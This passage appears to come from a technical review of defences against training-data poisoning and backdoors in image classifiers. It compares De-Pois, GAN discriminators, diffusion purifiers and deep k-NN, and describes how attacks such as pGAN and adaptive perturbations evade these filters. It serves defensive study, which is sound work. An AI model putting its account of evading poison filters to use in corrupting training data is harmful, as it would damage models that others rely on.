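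The threshold can work despite this misreading, because it only requires poison to score lower than clean data. The training objective does not ensure this, because the critic learns to lower the scores of examples that look like the generator's output. Poison scores low if its altered pixels resemble the generator's flaws, which may happen by chance, but it may not if it differs from clean data in some other way.

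### Where the threshold comes from

The defender has no list of poisons, so De-Pois sets the threshold from the scores of the trusted and synthetic examples. Chen and colleagues found that these scores nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The threshold is

threshold = μ + z · σ,

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and z sets how far below the mean the cut-off lies. On CIFAR-10, μ was −0.5726 and σ was 0.2109. Chen and colleagues chose z = −1.96, which gives

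−0.5726 − 1.96 × 0.2109 ≈ −0.986.

An image that scores −0.8 stays in the training set, and one that scores −1.1 does not.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a significance level of 5%, which is correct for a test that rejects values at both extremes. In a normal distribution, 2.5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, and another 2.5% lie more than 1.96 above it. De-Pois rejects only low scores, so it should discard 2.5% of clean data. Discarding 5% would require z = −1.645 and a threshold of about −0.920.

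| Clean data discarded | z | Threshold | Clean images lost out of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −1.96 | −0.986 | 1,000 |
| 5% | −1.645 | −0.920 | 2,000 |

The mistake lowers the threshold, so the filter removes fewer clean examples but also lets through any poison that scores between −0.986 and −0.920.

The 2.5% figure holds only if new clean examples score like the ones used to set the threshold. But the critic was trained on those examples, and a network's outputs often differ between training data and new data. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained large critics on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critics' loss on those digits drifted away from their loss on other digits. If new clean images score lower than the training images, De-Pois will discard more than 2.5% of the new ones. A defender could reduce this error by keeping some trusted images out of training and using their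 scores to choose the threshold.

Using one threshold for all classes is also a problem, because training does not determine how the critic's scores for one class compare with those for another. For example, adding a constant to the scores of every image labelled "frog" would leave the training objective unchanged, because the scores of real and generated frogs would change by the same amount.

Suppose half the images are airplanes with a mean score of −0.45, half are frogs with a mean of −0.70, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.17. The overall mean and standard deviation would then almost exactly match those that Chen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The threshold of −0.986 would discard about 4.6% of the clean frogs but only 0.1% of the clean airplanes. A poisoned airplane's score could also fall much further below its class mean than a poisoned frog's before the image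 was rejected. A separate threshold for each class would solve this, but each would have to be estimated from fewer trusted examples.

### Results on five attacks

Chen and colleagues tried De-Pois on four main attacks. One was the clean-label convex polytope attack on CIFAR-10, where deep k-NN did somewhat better. The other three were:

- label flips on Fourclass, a dataset of 862 points in two dimensions
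- poisoned CIFAR-10 images from a GAN that an attacker had trained to produce harmful but realistic examples
- poisoned records in a set of 1,460 house sales, where the model predicts a price

They compared De-Pois with defences suited to each attack. The centroid method removes examples far from the centre of their class. DUTI uses trusted examples to find errors in the rest of the data. Sever repeatedly trains a model and removes outliers, and TRIM trains a regression model on the examples it fits best. With one poison for every five clean examples and a 20% trusted set, the results were:

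| Attack | Defence | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | De-Pois | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| | Sever | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| | DUTI | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| | Centroid method | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GAN-made poison | De-Pois | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| | Centroid method | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| House prices | De-Pois | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| | DUTI | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| | Sever | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | TRIM | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Accuracy here is the share of examples that the defence correctly labels as clean or poisoned. It does not measure whether the attack would still succeed after training on the remaining data.

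De-Pois did best against label flips, outperforming all three alternatives at every poisoning rate tested. This is evidence that a conditional critic can detect mismatched labels, but the test data were only two classes of points on a plane. Chen and colleagues did not test label flips on images, so the experiment does not show whether the critic would detect an airplane labelled "frog".

On house price data, De-Pois did better than DUTI and Sever when the poisoning rate was below 20%, and worse when it was higher. Chen and colleagues think DUTI and Sever benefit from retraining after they remove outliers, which gives them more chances to find the remaining poison.

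The results were weakest on GAN-made poison, where accuracy ranged from 0.76 with a 5% trusted set to 0.83 with a 30% trusted set. The attacker's GAN has a setting that trades damage for realism, and Chen and colleagues used a middle value. They note that more realistic poison is harder for both De-Pois and the centroid method to detect. This is a serious limitation for De-Pois because its critic measures realism, which the attacker can increase.

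These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract, which reports average accuracy and F1 above 0.9. At the poisoning rate in the table, De-Pois averaged 0.85 accuracy and 0.87 F1 over the four main attacks. With a 30% trusted set, the averages were 0.88 and 0.89. The abstract's averages may include results at lower poisoning rates, but they obscure a large difference between attacks.

The F1 scores also need careful interpretation, because F1 depends on whether clean or poisoned examples count as positive. Accuracy, F1 and recall (the share of positive examples that a method identifies) together determine the share of tested examples that were positive. For De-Pois on house prices, that share is about 84%. With one poisoned example for every five clean ones, 83% of the data is clean, so the positive examples appear to be the clean ones.

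On that reading, a filter that discarded nothing would have an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91. De-Pois scored 0.84 and 0.91 on house prices, so it was hardly better than no filter. It kept 98% of the clean records but seems to have kept most of the poisoned ones too. Against label flips, by the same calculation, it seems to have kept about 95% of the clean points and caught roughly four fifths of the flips. These are rough estimates, because the published figures are averages over five runs and some of the baselines' figures do not fit any possible mix of clean and poisoned data.

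In a fifth test, on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues created the poisoned examples with a direct gradient method, which uses a model's gradients to calculate how to alter the training data. De-Pois's accuracy was on average 13% higher than the centroid method's, and its F1 was 10% higher.

Chen and colleagues call De-Pois "attack-agnostic", meaning that it works without knowledge of the attack. They tested it on a wider range of attacks than deep k-NN was tested on, including attacks on regression. But none of the five attacks was a backdoor or was designed to evade De-Pois. *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq, 2022) later showed that an attacker who knew the design could evade it.

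### How much De-Pois depends on the trusted set

De-Pois learns about clean data only from the trusted set. When Chen and colleagues shrank this set from 5% of the dataset to 0.5%, accuracy and F1 fell from about 90% to 70% on average across the clean-label, label-flip and house-price tests.

The same percentage means very different numbers of examples in these datasets. In CIFAR-10, 0.5% is 250 images, but it is only three points in Fourclass, which has about 600 training points, and five in the house price data. A fall to 70% is unsurprising when a GAN has only a handful of examples to learn from, and the average does not show how well De-Pois would do with a few hundred images.

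CIFAR-10 needs a larger trusted set. Against the clean-label attack, accuracy was 0.87 with a 20% trusted set but only 0.76 with a 5% set, which is still 2,500 images. If recall was computed with clean examples as positive, accuracy fell because De-Pois wrongly discarded more clean images, 26% with the smaller set compared with about 6% with the larger one. The threshold should have discarded 2.5% in both cases. A critic trained on too few real images would produce this pattern if it gave low scores to clean images it had never seen.

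Poison in the trusted set also weakens the method. When Chen and colleagues mixed some in, accuracy and F1 fell by 10% on average. Adding more changed them by less than 5% until poison made up about 20% of the trusted set, after which performance dropped quickly.

The GAN tolerated more poison in its trusted set than other methods have. Han and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues, who found that five other defences with trusted sets failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. The GAN may tolerate more because it learns from thousands of examples, so a few poisons only slightly change what it learns about clean data. But the test did not include an attacker who chose which poisons entered the trusted set. Such an attacker could use many similar poisons, which the first GAN might then imitate in its synthetic examples.

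A set of 10,000 images checked by eye could realistically be contaminated, since the annotators in the study by Zeng and colleagues missed more than 86% of clean-label poisons.

The trusted set must also cover every class. The first GAN cannot generate useful examples of a class missing from the trusted set, so the critic has no basis for scoring that class. When Chen and colleagues left up to five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes out of the trusted set, accuracy, recall and F1 all fell as more classes were removed. A new category in scraped data would cause the same problem.

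Having many classes makes the task harder even when none is missing. De-Pois's accuracy was 6% lower and its F1 3% lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, averaged over poisoning rates from 5% to 30%. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so a 20% trusted set contains 1,000 images of each CIFAR-10 class but only 100 of each CIFAR-100 class.

Training the GANs takes much longer than using the critic. On an Nvidia GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card, the first GAN needed 544 seconds for every 500 synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and the second needed 654 seconds for every 500 training images. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, training would take about 12 hours for the 40,000 synthetic images and another 18 hours for the critic. Scoring 1,000 images then takes about a tenth of a second. The long training might be acceptable for a dataset that a developer cleans once, but new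 classes or a change in the kind of data would require retraining.

Later methods try to reduce the need for trusted data. SAGE (Han et al., 2026), which does not use a GAN, starts with two verified clean CIFAR-10 images from each class and two confirmed poisons, 22 images in total. It uses a feature network trained on CIFAR-100 to measure how similar each suspect image is to these 22, and discards the image if the two poisons receive at least half of the total similarity weight. Against clean-label attacks without triggers, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average in every CIFAR-10 setting, while discarding no more than 2% of the training data.

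The defender must already have found two poisons from the attack, which is difficult when inspection misses most of them. Class coverage mattered here too. SAGE wrongly discarded 180 to 220 clean images when Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images evenly from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked them at random.

A GAN-based cleaner can also work without a trusted set. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes training a GAN directly on the suspect data, on the assumption that the clean majority will determine what the GAN learns.

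## Other generative cleaners and the weaknesses they share

De-Pois trains one critic for all classes and gives it each image together with its label. A simpler design trains a separate GAN for each class, so each network only has to determine whether an image belongs to its class. Other generative methods keep suspicious images and try to undo the attacker's changes.

### One discriminator per class

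Smutny (2025) tried the simpler design on MNIST, a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits. Smutny trained a separate GAN for each digit on 1,000 clean images of that digit, then kept only the discriminators and used their confidence scores as a filter. An image labelled "4" goes to the discriminator for 4s, and a low score flags it for a person to review.

To test for false labels, Smutny gave each discriminator 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 images of the other nine. The discriminator for 0s scored real 0s clearly higher than the other digits, so a threshold could catch other digits labelled "0". Most discriminators separated the digits less cleanly. The one for 4s scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s, so any threshold that kept the 4s would also keep 1s and 9s mislabelled as 4s.

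The discriminator for 4s probably failed because it was trained without any 1s or 9s. Smutny's results suggest that flips between similar-looking classes of images are hard for a GAN to detect, at least when it was trained on only one of the classes.

Smutny also tested altered images with correct labels. Each discriminator scored 2,000 images of its own digit, half of them with a pattern added at strength ε. The threshold was the average score of a separate set of clean images. The discriminators caught every altered image once ε reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. With the threshold left at zero, they caught few altered images until ε reached 0.1.

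This perfect detection rate comes with many false alarms. If clean scores are spread evenly around their average, a threshold set at that average flags about half of the clean images. The lower threshold in De-Pois should flag only about 2.5% of them. Smutny found the same number of false alarms at every ε and considers them a minor problem, because they only add to the images that someone has to review. That is reasonable for a few hundred images but not for millions.

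The alterations were also large. Clean-label attacks typically change each pixel by at most 8/255 or 16/255 of its range, which is about 0.03 or 0.06 if Smutny's ε uses the usual scale from 0 to 1. Smutny concedes that the discriminators may miss poison with an ε below 0.1, yet poison with an ε of 0.01 still increased the attack's success against a small classifier in the same study.

Smutny recommends the discriminators only as a first layer of detection before other methods, and mainly for a developer's most important classes. Protecting all ten digits would take 10,000 clean images.

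### Repairing an image instead of discarding it

Filtering requires deciding which images are poisoned. Purification can avoid this decision by passing every image through a generative model that makes it slightly more typical of natural images. This can work because a clean-label attack depends on a precise pattern of faint pixel changes, which the model can destroy while preserving the much coarser shapes and colours that make an image recognisable as, for example, a frog.

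Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, built purifiers from two kinds of generative model. One is an energy-based model, a network that gives each image x a number G(x), called its energy. Natural-looking images have low energy, and the poisoned images in their tests had higher energy than clean ones. The repair starts from the suspect image and repeats the step

x ← x − δ · ∇G(x) + √(2δ) · ε,

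where δ is a small step size, ∇G(x) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and ε is now fresh random noise. The middle term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise helps to break up whatever pattern the attacker added.

Too few steps leave the poison in place, while infinitely many would produce a random image from the model's learned distribution, unrelated to the original. An intermediate number removes the attacker's changes but keeps the image's class. Bhat and colleagues used 150 steps in their standard tests because by then a repaired poison was closer to the original clean image than to the poisoned version.

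Their other purifier is a diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of random noise. The defender adds noise to the suspect image over 75 steps, enough to hide the faint pattern, and the model then removes the noise. Diffusion models usually learn to reverse 1,000 steps, which erase the image completely, but Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on only the first 250. These shortened models generate poor images from scratch but seem slightly better at repair. In tests against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, at the larger pixel limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded 7.1% of the time after repair with the shortened model and 9.1% with the full one, a small difference given how much the results varied. Doubling the repair to 150 steps cut the attack's success from 7.1% to 4.2%, but also cut accuracy from 91.0% to 89.6%.

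*PUREVQ-GAN*, the method that trains directly on the suspect data, repairs images by compressing them. An encoder turns each CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors and replaces every vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones. A decoder then rebuilds the image from these replacements. Each replacement carries 9 bits, so the compressed image has only 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the raw pixels, leaving little room for the attacker's pattern. During training, a discriminator compares the rebuilt images with real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp pictures.

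### How well purification works

The following results are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then the model's accuracy on clean test images, both in per cent. Gradient matching is the attack that Geiping and colleagues introduced.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 / 94.8 | 44.0 / 94.9 | 46.0 / 89.8 |
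| JPEG compression | 0 / 90.0 | 1.8 / 92.9 | 0 / 90.4 |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.0 / 93.0 | 1.4 / 92.9 | 0 / 87.5 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0 / 90.9 | 1.6 / 91.0 | 0 / 91.5 |
| PUREVQ-GAN | 0 / 92.8 | 1.6 / 94.6 | 0 / 91.4 |

All four defences, including JPEG compression, which needs no generative model, nearly eliminate these attacks. The case for a generative purifier is stronger on harder datasets. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset that includes ImageNet pictures, Narcissus succeeded 18.9% of the time on average after JPEG compression, compared with 7.7% after energy-based repair and 4.8% after diffusion.

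Repair can also reduce accuracy more on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has many more classes than CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.2% without a defence, 63.3% with energy-based repair, 60.0% with JPEG compression and 50.5% with diffusion.

Diffusion and energy-based repair were less effective against stronger attacks. When Narcissus altered 10% of CIFAR-10, an entire class, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, it succeeded 6.4% of the time after diffusion and 52.5% after energy-based repair. With changes of up to 16/255, the figures rose to 69.4% and 77.5%. Alternating the two methods lowered the success rate to 53.8%, but choosing the number of repetitions took an extensive search.

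Purifiers have much looser requirements for their own training data than De-Pois. Bhat and colleagues trained some of theirs on photographs of flowers or faces, and these still protected CIFAR-10, with a small loss of accuracy for the energy-based model and a larger one for diffusion. Poison in the purifier's training data usually did little harm either. The exception was an energy-based model trained on Narcissus poison at 16/255, which let the same attack succeed 17.7% of the time, compared with 8.7% when the model's training data were clean. Purifiers can be trained on unrelated or poisoned data because they need to learn only what natural images look like in general, whereas De-Pois has to learn which images go with which labels.

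These purifiers change only the image, so they cannot correct a flipped label. To deal with this, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024) flag images whose predicted label changes during the diffusion process, repair them, and use a separately trained benign model to work out their true labels. They report that their method, *DataElixir*, mitigated nine backdoor attacks with little effect on accuracy.

DataElixir was less effective against a later attack. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that, on three image datasets, its backdoor succeeded 72% to 98% of the time without a defence and 51% to 82% of the time after cleaning with DataElixir.

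### Why diffusion has mostly replaced GANs

Most recent purifiers use diffusion. *ECLIPSE* (2024) trains a diffusion model on very few clean images to remove poison that lowers a model's overall accuracy. It reports better results than ten other defences and includes a test against an adaptive attack. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) blurs an image and then restores it with a text-to-image diffusion model, guided by descriptive tags such as "church" and "tower". It cleans the inputs to a trained model, not the training data, but it shows where research on purification is heading.

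One likely reason for the change is that a standard GAN generator starts from random numbers. To repair a particular photograph, a defender would first have to find the random numbers that reproduce it, or train another network to find them. Energy-based and diffusion models can start from the photograph itself. GANs are also harder to train. These practical advantages do not show that energy-based and diffusion models protect better than a GAN critic, and neither *PureGen* nor *PUREVQ-GAN* includes De-Pois in its comparisons.

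The main disadvantage is that the repeated steps take time. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) notes that energy-based repair of test images typically needed more than 1,000 steps, which was slow even on modern hardware. *PureGen* uses shorter procedures. On a Google TPU v3, a specialized AI chip, purifying CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes with the energy-based model and 70 minutes with diffusion, compared with about an hour to train one classifier.

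Speed is also why researchers returned to GANs in 2025. *PUREVQ-GAN*, which shares most of its authors with *PureGen*, repairs an image in a single pass and is reportedly more than 50 times faster than methods that need hundreds of steps. Most of the cleaning comes from compression, and the GAN mainly keeps the images sharp. When the team removed the discriminator, the compression still stopped the attacks, but the images became blurry and the classifier's accuracy fell.

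The accuracy figures for *PUREVQ-GAN* probably overstate how well it works. Its network trained on the same CIFAR-10 images it later repaired, including the poisoned 1%. The *PureGen* models in the table trained on other images, and Bhat and colleagues describe training on CIFAR-10 as a "cheating" baseline because that data includes the clean originals of the poisoned images. *PUREVQ-GAN* also describes purifying test images, which could remove a trigger even if the model had learned the backdoor. Its experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and three existing attacks, none of them designed to survive the compression.

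### Attackers who know about the critic

A critic is a neural network, and small, deliberate changes to an input can mislead most neural networks. Anani and colleagues tested whether this makes De-Pois vulnerable. They altered images of handwritten digits and counted an image as correctly handled if the critic rejected it or the classifier behind the critic still recognized the digit. They compared attacks aimed only at the classifier with attacks aimed at both networks. Some attackers had full access to the two networks, while others could only observe their outputs.

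| Access | Attack aimed at | Rejected by the critic | Correctly handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Classifier only | 35% | 36% |
| Full | Classifier and critic | 21% | 21% |
| Outputs only | Classifier only | 32% | 34% |
| Outputs only | Classifier and critic | 21% | 27% |

With full access and both networks as targets, the two percentages are identical. The classifier therefore misread every image that the critic let through.

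Knowing about the critic helped the attacker, but less than it appears from the headline figures of 21% and 27%, because an attacker who ignored the critic had already reduced the share of correctly handled images to about a third. In three of the four versions of the full-access attack, the critic rejected fewer images once the changes exceeded about 0.4 on the pixel scale, even though the tampering was more obvious. That fits the weakness in De-Pois's training, which does not determine how the critic scores images unlike those it was trained on.

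Anani and colleagues measured how an existing classifier labelled the altered images, but they did not retrain a classifier on the ones that got through, so the study does not show how much such an attack would damage a model trained on the filtered data. An image that fools a trained model is not necessarily an effective poison. They also used only handwritten digits, which are much simpler than photographs. In the results in the table, each pixel could change by up to 0.7, more than 20 times the 8/255 limit common in clean-label attacks, so a person would probably notice many of the changes. The experiment shows that De-Pois's critic is not secure by itself, but it does not show that subtle poison can get past the critic and then corrupt a model.

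### Poison that a GAN makes look genuine

Attackers can also use GANs to produce poison. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) studied the trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection. Their system, pGAN, trains a generator against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish poison from genuine data, and a classifier, which stands in for the victim's model. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the weight on realism in the generator's objective, and the remaining weight goes to damage.

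At α = 1, pGAN is an ordinary GAN that imitates genuine data and is not trained to do harm. At α = 0, its training does not reward realism. Values in between tend to produce examples near the boundary between two classes. On a task with the digits 3 and 5, many of the poisons combined features of both digits, and all were labelled "5". With sneakers and ankle boots, the poisons looked like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, which are hard to tell from genuine items.

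Lower values of α did more damage. At α = 0.1, replacing 40% of the training data with poison raised the error on the two digits from 2.5% to more than 12%. The effect on the shoes was smaller, although that task started with a higher error. A more selective attack needed far less poison. In a task with all ten digits, 4% poison raised the share of 3s that the model misread as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly.

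Muñoz-González and colleagues then tested whether a filter could remove the poison. The filter measured how far each training example lay from its nearest neighbours in a set of trusted examples. They set its threshold to discard either 5% or 10% of the genuine data. At every α from 0.1 upwards, it discarded a smaller share of the poisons than of the genuine examples, so filtering slightly increased the proportion of poison in the training data.

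A filter that catches few poisons can still be useful, because the threat of detection can force an attacker to choose more realistic, less damaging ones. This threat has little effect when two classes look alike. Even at α = 0, the filter did not reject many of the fake 5s, since a 3 looks much like a 5.

This is a worst case, because the attackers had full knowledge of the victim's system and controlled the labels of their poisons. The filter was also not a GAN critic. But pGAN's generator is trained against a discriminator, so a defence that scores realism may be particularly bad at catching its poisons. De-Pois did worst on GAN-made poison, which is consistent with this.

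Like defenders, attackers have begun to use diffusion models. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* reports that some clean images make much better starting points for poisons than others, and it generates suitable ones instead of picking images at random.

### Why rare genuine examples score badly

The filter in the pGAN experiment rejected genuine digits more often than poisons because some genuine digits are unusual. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that their generator rarely produced points in regions with few genuine examples, so most of its poison looked typical. People's handwriting is more varied, so a filter that discards untypical digits will remove strange but genuine 5s and keep fake 5s that look ordinary.

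A larger dataset does not solve this problem if the trusted set stays small. As Han and colleagues point out, clean examples show only how clean data are distributed, so a defence based on them has to treat every departure from that distribution as suspicious. Suppose one frog photograph in 2,000 shows a frog from below, through glass. A random trusted set of 1,000 frog photographs has a 61% chance of containing no such picture, which would leave the critic with no genuine example of this kind. Han and colleagues also use verified poisons, which the defender can use to identify which departures to worry about.

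GANs can make this worse through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that pGAN, like other GANs, is prone to it. In De-Pois, the effect would depend on which of its GANs collapsed.

If the GAN that produces the synthetic images collapses, rare examples become rarer in the critic's training data. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 trusted images are unusual, and none of the 40,000 synthetic images are. Unusual images then make up 0.2% of the critic's training data instead of 1%. The threshold may also become stricter. If the synthetic images are all typical, their scores will probably vary less, which brings the threshold closer to the average and excludes more unusual genuine images.

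If the GAN that supplies the critic collapses, the effect may be the opposite. Training lowers the critic's scores for images like those its generator produces. A rare kind of image that the generator never produces could therefore keep a high score, provided the critic was trained on real examples of it, and poison that resembles those images might score highly too. Chen and colleagues did not report how De-Pois treated rare examples, so the size of either effect is unknown.

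A single-class discriminator has a similar bias. Smutny suggests using one to remove blurry or badly framed images as well as poison, but warns that relying on it too much could leave the dataset without enough variety.

Purification keeps rare examples in the dataset but may make them less unusual. Bhat and colleagues describe how their energy-based model repairs a picture of a horse by replacing suspicious details with ones more typical of horses. An unusual horse could lose the details that made its picture worth keeping. Yu and colleagues criticize earlier diffusion methods, including DataElixir, for changing fine details and sometimes the meaning of an image. Average test accuracy may not reveal the damage to rare examples, because they make up little of the test set.

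Purifying fewer images can limit the damage. Bhat and colleagues purified only the images with the highest energy. Against Narcissus with 1% poison and changes of up to 16/255, accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 86.2% when diffusion purified every image, and the attack's success rate remained between 5% and 6%. But unusual genuine images may also have high energy, so the method probably still alters many of the rare examples that most need protection.

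## When each method helps, and what it costs

A defender usually doesn't know what kind of poison to expect, and no cleaning method handles every kind. The table below gives a verdict for each common situation. "Tested" means the verdict rests on experiments, often on only one or two datasets and sometimes with a close variant of the method. "Reasoned" means the verdict follows from how the method works and still needs an experiment to confirm it. "GAN rejection" refers to De-Pois and similar filters.

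| Situation | Neighbour relabelling | Deep k-NN | GAN rejection | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered label flips | Helps if classes are well separated, can backfire otherwise (tested) | Helps, and is the safer default (tested) | Good on points in a plane, poor on similar-looking digits (tested) | No help, because it leaves labels alone (reasoned) |
| Clustered label flips | Unreliable (tested) | Partial help, if the features come from a network that never saw the labels (tested) | May help, because it scores each example separately (reasoned) | No help (reasoned) |
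| Feature-collision poison | Breaks the attack but adds wrong labels (reasoned) | Strong while clean neighbours outnumber the poisons (tested) | Partial help (tested) | Strong (tested) |
| Clean-label poison within its own class | Little help (reasoned) | Partial help at best (tested) | Depends on how the altered pixels look to the critic (reasoned) | Strong when 1% of the data is poison (tested) |
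| Backdoors | Helps only if the labels are false and the trigger has not shaped the features (reasoned) | Partial help when the attacker changes only labels (tested) | Doubtful (reasoned) | Strong against faint triggers, weak when poison is plentiful and the changes are larger (tested) |
| Regression | Does not apply without classes (reasoned) | Does not apply without classes (reasoned) | Barely better than no filter on house prices (tested) | Does not apply to tables of numbers as designed (reasoned) |
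| No trusted data | Possible with public features, but k and η are guesses (reasoned) | Possible with public features (tested) | De-Pois cannot run (reasoned) | Works with a model trained on other images (tested) |
| Rare classes | Tends to erase them (reasoned) | Needs copies of the rare examples (tested) | Weak, with too few examples to learn from (reasoned) | Keeps them but may make them more typical (reasoned) |

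### False labels

The conclusion about clustered flips is based on Dey and Islam, who ran one neighbour check in several feature spaces. In their dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 flipped labels belonged to dogs, and all but one of the new labels were "cat". They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a flipped label is ranked as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

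The check scored 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without those labels. Features from a network trained on the correct labels raised the score only to 0.995. A defender without any trusted data can therefore get most of the benefit of clean features from a public network.

Published advice conflicts on whether nearest-neighbour checks help against manipulated labels. Han and colleagues write that deep k-NN offers no advantage against such attacks because it relies on the labels of the whole training set. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes neighbour checks as especially useful against label flips. Dey and Islam's result supports the survey, as long as the features are independent of the suspect labels.

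A good detection score does not guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam also retrained a network on the data each defence kept. Confident Learning, which finds label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities, had a higher AUROC than their preferred check on two of four pairs of classes. But on dog-to-cat, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after filtering with Confident Learning as after filtering with their check.

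The paper's preferred check compares each image with the average feature vector of every class. On the truck-to-deer pair, it removed the backdoor by deleting 6% of the data. SPECTRE, an established filter that looks for unusual examples within each class, left slightly more of the attack and deleted 20% of every class. At least 8,500 of the 10,000 images it deleted had correct labels. The preferred check left about a quarter of the attack on the other three pairs, and was the first to fail against an attacker who knew the defence.

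### Altered images with correct labels

Deep k-NN stopped every clean-label attack in earlier tests, but not in later ones. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) used the same split of CIFAR-10 as Peri and colleagues, with 500 images for fine-tuning, but assumed an attacker who could poison up to 14% of the data and knew the feature network exactly. Among attacks that succeeded without a defence, the average share that still succeeded after deep k-NN, across four network designs, was 8% for feature collision, 48% for gradient matching and 66% for Bullseye Polytope.

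The number of poisons probably explains much of this. If the 14% refers to the 500 fine-tuning images, the attacker had about 70 poisons aimed at a class of 50 frogs, so no choice of k can guarantee that the frogs outvote the poisons. De Gaspari and colleagues found that deep k-NN generally worked when the attacker had fewer poisons.

The vote stopped half of the gradient matching attacks, even though gradient matching does not deliberately move poisons towards the target in feature space. This may be because only the last layer was trained. An example's effect on that layer's weights is its feature vector multiplied by the errors in its class scores, so a poison that pushes the weights in the same direction as the target needs a feature vector that points in nearly the same direction as the target's. When every layer trains, this constraint disappears, and the vote may do worse.

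The experiment also included a feature network trained on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but a different mix of images. These less closely matched features did not consistently weaken the defence. With an 18-layer network, switching to them raised the success rate of feature collision after deep k-NN from 16% to 28%, but lowered that of Bullseye Polytope from 96% to 82% and that of gradient matching from 48% to 36%.

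De Gaspari and colleagues were testing deep k-NN as a rival to their own defence, which compares an image's statistics at many layers with those of each class. Their defence kept the success rate of all three attacks to about 4% or less. Such comparisons can depend heavily on the setup. In their tests, EPIC, a filter based on how each example would change the network, stopped every attack but reduced accuracy from 89% to 74% or lower. In the tests reported in *PUREVQ-GAN*, 10% to 42% of attacks got past EPIC, but accuracy never fell below about 82%.

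### Data other than photographs

Malware detection provides a more independent test. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) applied deep k-NN to Android apps after an attack corrupted their labels. With k = 11 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, filtering raised a neural network's malware detection rate by 20% but lowered that of a gradient-boosted tree model by 20%. The study suggests that removing examples shifted the training data in a way that harmed the tree model.

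Results were also mixed when the attacker aimed to cause a particular error. The filter helped in some configurations, but it had no effect on a linear model and made the attack on the neural network more successful. Because a result for one kind of model may not apply to another, a defender working with tables or app features should retrain the intended model on the filtered data and test it.

Neighbour relabelling is also still used as a baseline. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes the method of Paudice and colleagues and measures accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on poisoned labels, which is the result that matters most to a user. Independent tests of De-Pois are harder to find. De Gaspari and colleagues left it out of their comparison, and Anani and colleagues attacked its critic without retraining a model.

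### Deep k-NN and De-Pois on the same attack

Chen and colleagues compared De-Pois with deep k-NN on CIFAR-10, using the convex polytope attack and one poison for every five clean images. When the trusted set was 5% of the data, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.756 and deep k-NN 0.915. At 30%, De-Pois was slightly ahead, at 0.927 against 0.912. Deep k-NN votes without using the trusted set, so its accuracy stayed between 0.905 and 0.918 throughout.

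De-Pois's lead at 30% is smaller than the spread of ±0.02 reported for each method. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how many poisoned images each method missed. Since five sixths of the images were clean, a filter that discarded nothing would score 0.833, higher than De-Pois with the small trusted set.

We can estimate the missing figure from the published scores. With 20% trusted data, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.869, a recall of 0.938 and an F1 of 0.923. As in the house-price test, these numbers are consistent only if "positive" means clean, so recall is the share of clean images kept.

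With 500 clean images and 100 poisons, a recall of 0.938 means that De-Pois kept 469 clean images. An accuracy of 0.869 means about 521 correct decisions, so it caught 52 poisons and missed 48. Calculating from F1 instead of accuracy gives 47 missed poisons. For deep k-NN, accuracy gives 17 missed poisons and F1 gives 23.

| Trusted data | Defence | Accuracy | Clean images discarded | Poisons missed (estimated) |
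|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | De-Pois | 0.756 | 26% | 2–18% |
| 5% | Deep k-NN | 0.915 | 7% | 14% |
| 20% | De-Pois | 0.869 | 6% | About 47% |
| 20% | Deep k-NN | 0.909 | 7.5% | 17–23% |
| 30% | De-Pois | 0.927 | 3% | 27–28% |
| 30% | Deep k-NN | 0.912 | 7% | 18–19% |

At 30%, De-Pois has the highest accuracy because it keeps more clean images, though it also seems to let more poisons through. At 5%, it discards a quarter of the clean images but catches most of the poison. A defender mainly concerned with the attack might prefer that result, even though its accuracy is the lowest in the table.

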